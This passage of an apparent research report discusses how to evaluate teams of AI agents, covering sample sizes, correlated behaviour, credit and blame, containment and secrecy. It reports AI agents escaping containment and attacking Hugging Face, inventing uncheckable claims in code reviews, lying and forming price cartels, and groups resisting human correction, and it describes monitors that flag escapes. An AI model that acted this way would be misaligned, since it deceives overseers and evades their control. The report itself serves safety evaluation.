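| 80 | 0.3 | about 3,940 | 49 |

Making the groups larger adds little information. At a correlation of 0.3, a group of ten provides as much information as 2.7 independent agents, and a group of 80 provides as much as 3.2. A test with sixteen groups of ten would have about a 31% chance of detecting the increase if the evaluators accounted for the correlation. If they ignored it, they would too often mistake chance for a real effect.

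If a group gets only one score, such as whether it broke into the network, each condition needs 160 groups, or 1,600 agents at ten per group.

Testing many combinations requires even more runs, because some differences will look significant by chance. *Inter-Agent Influence* planned its sample size using a stricter significance level to allow for 216 comparisons. With the same correction for 252 comparisons, evaluators would need about 420 independent runs per condition instead of 160.

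#### Evidence that agents behave alike

The 18 of 30 Anthropic agents that chose the same branch name had all started at the same time. In another of the company's experiments, where agents wrote and criticised short stories, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best collectively by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

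These examples suggest that the correlation can be high, but they don't measure it. If every agent has a 60% chance of choosing a certain branch name, regardless of what the others do, about 18 of 30 agents will choose it in every group. The agents look alike, but ρ is zero because the groups don't differ beyond chance. The story title may be another such case, since it recurred across separate runs.

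The correlation between agents in the same group is high when most agents in one group break a rule and most in another don't. Evaluators can estimate it only by running several groups. The estimate may not carry over to real use, because Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different information and come from different developers.

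Shared habits are a problem even if ρ is zero, because they can make the result very precise for one model in one scenario without making it more informative about other models.

#### Rare failures of whole groups

Anderson describes two ways many agents could start misbehaving at once. A harmful idea could spread from agent to agent, or something in an environment they share, such as a company's code repository, could affect them all directly.

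Suppose that all ten agents misbehave in 1% of groups and none do in the rest. Evaluators would need about 300 groups, or 3,000 agents, for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If each agent instead had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, 30 groups of ten would be enough. The required sample size is therefore an obstacle to testing rare propensities, including most of those that matter for loss of control.

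They are much less of an obstacle if teamwork greatly increases a capability. If a single agent with a matched budget succeeds 5% of the time and a team succeeds 40% of the time, roughly 19 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cyber test could include that many runs. Anthropic has already run 120 episodes per model in its experiment with three agents on one server, so developers can reach useful sample sizes.

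### Credit, blame and partial success

When a team of agents succeeds, it can be hard to determine how much each one contributed. Suppose an attack requires a password and two agents each know a different half of it. The attack fails if either agent is removed, so each seems to deserve all the credit. If both know the whole password, the attack still succeeds when either is removed, so neither seems to deserve any credit.

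The Shapley value, a method from game theory, resolves this by averaging how much an agent adds across every order in which the agents could join the team. It gives each agent half the credit in both examples. But to calculate it, evaluators have to know how well every possible subgroup would do. A team of five has 31 subgroups, including the full team, and a team of ten has 1,023. At 160 runs per subgroup, a team of ten would require about 164,000 runs.

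Safety decisions rarely depend on how much each agent contributed to a team's success. A developer can compare the team's overall success with that of a single agent. Individual contributions matter more when the team includes other developers' models, because a developer may need to know whether its own model made the attack possible. Rerunning the test with an older model in its place would often answer that question well enough.

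Anderson warns that developers may train groups of agents by rewarding each one for its apparent contribution. Agents could then learn to claim credit for other agents' work, let others do the work, or hide what they have done so that nobody else can take credit for it. An evaluator who relied on such agents' own reports would be misled.

#### Who is to blame

Tests of propensity also need to identify misconduct, which can be difficult even with two agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* counted false claims in code reviews, but the count left out claims that nobody could check. The paper examined 30 approvals from deception runs with no recorded false claim. In 24 of them, the influencer had won the approval at least partly with an uncheckable claim, and it admitted to inventing such a claim in only one case. The count therefore understates how often agents made things up.

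When several agents interact, misconduct may not be visible in any single agent's record. One agent could collect customers' names, another their addresses and a third their travel dates, each for an apparently legitimate reason, and together they would have a list of houses and the dates when each will be empty. An evaluator has to judge the plan as a whole and then decide which agents, if any, understood it.

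#### When to stop counting

The score also depends on when the evaluator stops the test. In the three office reviews, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 5.0 percentage points at the reviewer's first reply and by 31.3 points after eight turns. A shorter test would make slow forms of influence look almost harmless.

Partial success is also hard to score for a team. Suppose an attack on a network takes 32 steps and five agents each complete 12. If they all complete the same 12, the team has got no further than one agent could, but if they complete different steps, they may have finished the attack between them. The steps also have to connect, because access to a database is useless to a team that can't get the data out. Evaluators should therefore score the furthest point the team reaches as a whole instead of adding up the agents' scores.

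These difficulties are greatest for persuasion and AI research, because changes in belief are hard to measure and experts may disagree about the quality of a piece of research. They are much smaller for cyber offence, where testers can check whether the team got the data, and for running a business, where they can check the bank balance. Self-replication also has a clear outcome, which is whether the copy runs on the new machine, so the lack of a group test for it must have some other cause.

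### Keeping groups contained

A multi-agent test needs agents that can communicate, but containment often depends on keeping them apart. OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, but for some samples it turned on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which could then talk to each other. The attack on Hugging Face began in what OpenAI calls routine testing of cyber capabilities, so a test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to warn about.

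OpenAI suspended several kinds of work in the following months:

- **In early August 2026**, it paused work on Astra, then unreleased, that didn't meet new security requirements, as Help Net Security reported.
- **On 18 August**, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. So did many research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
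- **After 20 September**, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A model in training had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the pause.

Most of these measures concerned training, and they also affected work with single agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency both to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. The pauses therefore don't show that OpenAI considers groups too dangerous to test. Trajectory Labs is a more direct example of a group test leading to fewer tests, because it suspended all its safety tests after its Gemini agents probed Epoch AI's website.

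#### Safer tests, but less realistic ones

OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Models must also pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

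These protections cost money. The Next Web reports that one new monitoring method adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for OpenAI's most capable training runs, where OpenAI requires it. They may also work fairly well. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. The September escape is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

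Better containment should make group tests easier to justify. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a multi-agent test of a skill a model would need to escape human control. The test would need a matched baseline to show whether teamwork helps.

Containment is a good reason for caution with cyber offence and self-replication, where a realistic test needs a network that resembles the outside world. Testing groups on research, pricing or simulated crises doesn't require internet access, so containment is a poor reason to avoid it. The pauses may keep some gaps open, but they can't explain why the 2025 survey found so few tests, because the survey appeared more than a year before them.

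### What companies keep to themselves

Companies may have tested groups of agents without publishing the results. The European code only requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with high-level descriptions of the results. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers this an improvement, because many of the documents companies publish with their models omit safety tests entirely. Outside evaluators may not be able to publish the missing results either, because they have to follow strict confidentiality rules, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains.

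Some tests may have been kept secret, most plausibly those involving weapons, because a detailed account of how a team of agents divided up a biological weapons project could serve as instructions for someone else. Companies might also withhold tests involving AI research, since the results could reveal how quickly they are automating their work. Anthropic already withholds most of its internal productivity data for competitive reasons.

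However, a company can reveal that it ran a test without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic publishes single-agent scores on virology questions without the questions themselves, and it could do the same for a team of agents. A statement that five agents did no better than one would be reassuring and would hardly help an attacker.

The lack of any such statement is some evidence that these tests are rare. Suppose companies publicly mention each secret test with 30% probability, independently of the others. If they had run five tests of teams on weapons tasks, there would be a 17% chance (0.7^5) that none became public. With ten tests, the chance would be about 3%. But these decisions aren't really independent. If every company had a policy of never mentioning such tests, outsiders would see none, no matter how many were run.

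Secrecy also can't explain why academic researchers haven't published multi-agent tests of self-replication. They could run small models that anyone can download on machines they control, and report the success rate without releasing the code.

### The case for testing agents one at a time

Group tests may also be rare because they add little. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so if that model can't perform an essential step with any prompt or tool, ten copies probably can't either. A group mostly adds time, memory and parallel work, and evaluators can provide much of that by giving a single agent a larger budget.

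The best evidence for this view is Tran and Kiela's comparison of a single agent with groups of agents at equal thinking budgets. The single agent did about as well as the groups on both sets of questions, with three families of models and against five ways of organising the group, including debate, working in sequence and dividing a problem into parts. It did worse only when it had difficulty using the material it was given. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of groups come from extra computation and from how the agents handle context.

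Anthropic's search for software flaws provides weaker support, because its swarm and its independent agents seemed about equally efficient in the core code.

Single-agent methods can also help with misconduct in groups. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make the model resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. That may overstate the change, because Andon Labs still saw cartels in 4 of 12 runs with Opus 4.8. Even so, the example suggests that a group can misbehave because of how a developer trained its members, and that changing their training can help. Finding the cartels still required a game with several agents.

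Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. If they are right, developers have less need to test large groups for it. Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, in which case the study would understate the danger.

#### Whether a safety margin is enough

Developers could account for groups of agents without testing them, by adding safeguards before a single agent reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a 30% success rate would be dangerous and a team is at most 1.5 times as successful as one agent. A company that adds safeguards when a single agent reaches 20% would then have them in place by the time a team could reach 30%.

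It is hard to know how large the margin should be. The team of GPT-4 hacking agents exploited about twice as many flaws as a single agent did, so a margin of 1.5 would have been too small. Choosing a sensible margin requires testing at least a few groups on each kind of task.

Mixed teams may need a larger margin. For example, an attack might require finding a flaw and then exploiting it. Suppose one model finds flaws 90% of the time but exploits them only 20% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. Each model alone would succeed in 18% of attacks (0.9 × 0.2), but together they would succeed in 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if each did the step it is better at. Evaluators who measure only each model's overall success would miss this gain, but those who also score each step separately could predict it without running a team.

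#### Where single-agent tests are enough

The argument for single-agent tests holds when the threat is a novice making a known biological weapon. The novice probably needs reliable explanations and practical skill more than a large amount of parallel work. Evaluators can test the explanations with one model, and adding agents doesn't make the novice better at handling cells. The argument also holds for classifying any model that has already crossed a threshold on its own.

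This argument is less convincing for cyber attacks against active defenders, where working in parallel could matter even if it saves no tokens. It is also less convincing for self-replication, because an agent that has been shut down can't restart itself, but another agent can restart it. In AI research, a single agent's error rate doesn't measure how often other agents will catch its errors or build on them.

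Anderson argues more generally that safety doesn't necessarily carry over from individuals to groups. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can each accept correction from people while the group resists it. A single-agent test might reveal a bad tendency in one member, but not how a swarm would develop or what it could do. No single-agent test can show collusion itself. An evaluator can ask a lone agent whether it would join a cartel, but can't observe whether the other members would keep to the agreed price.
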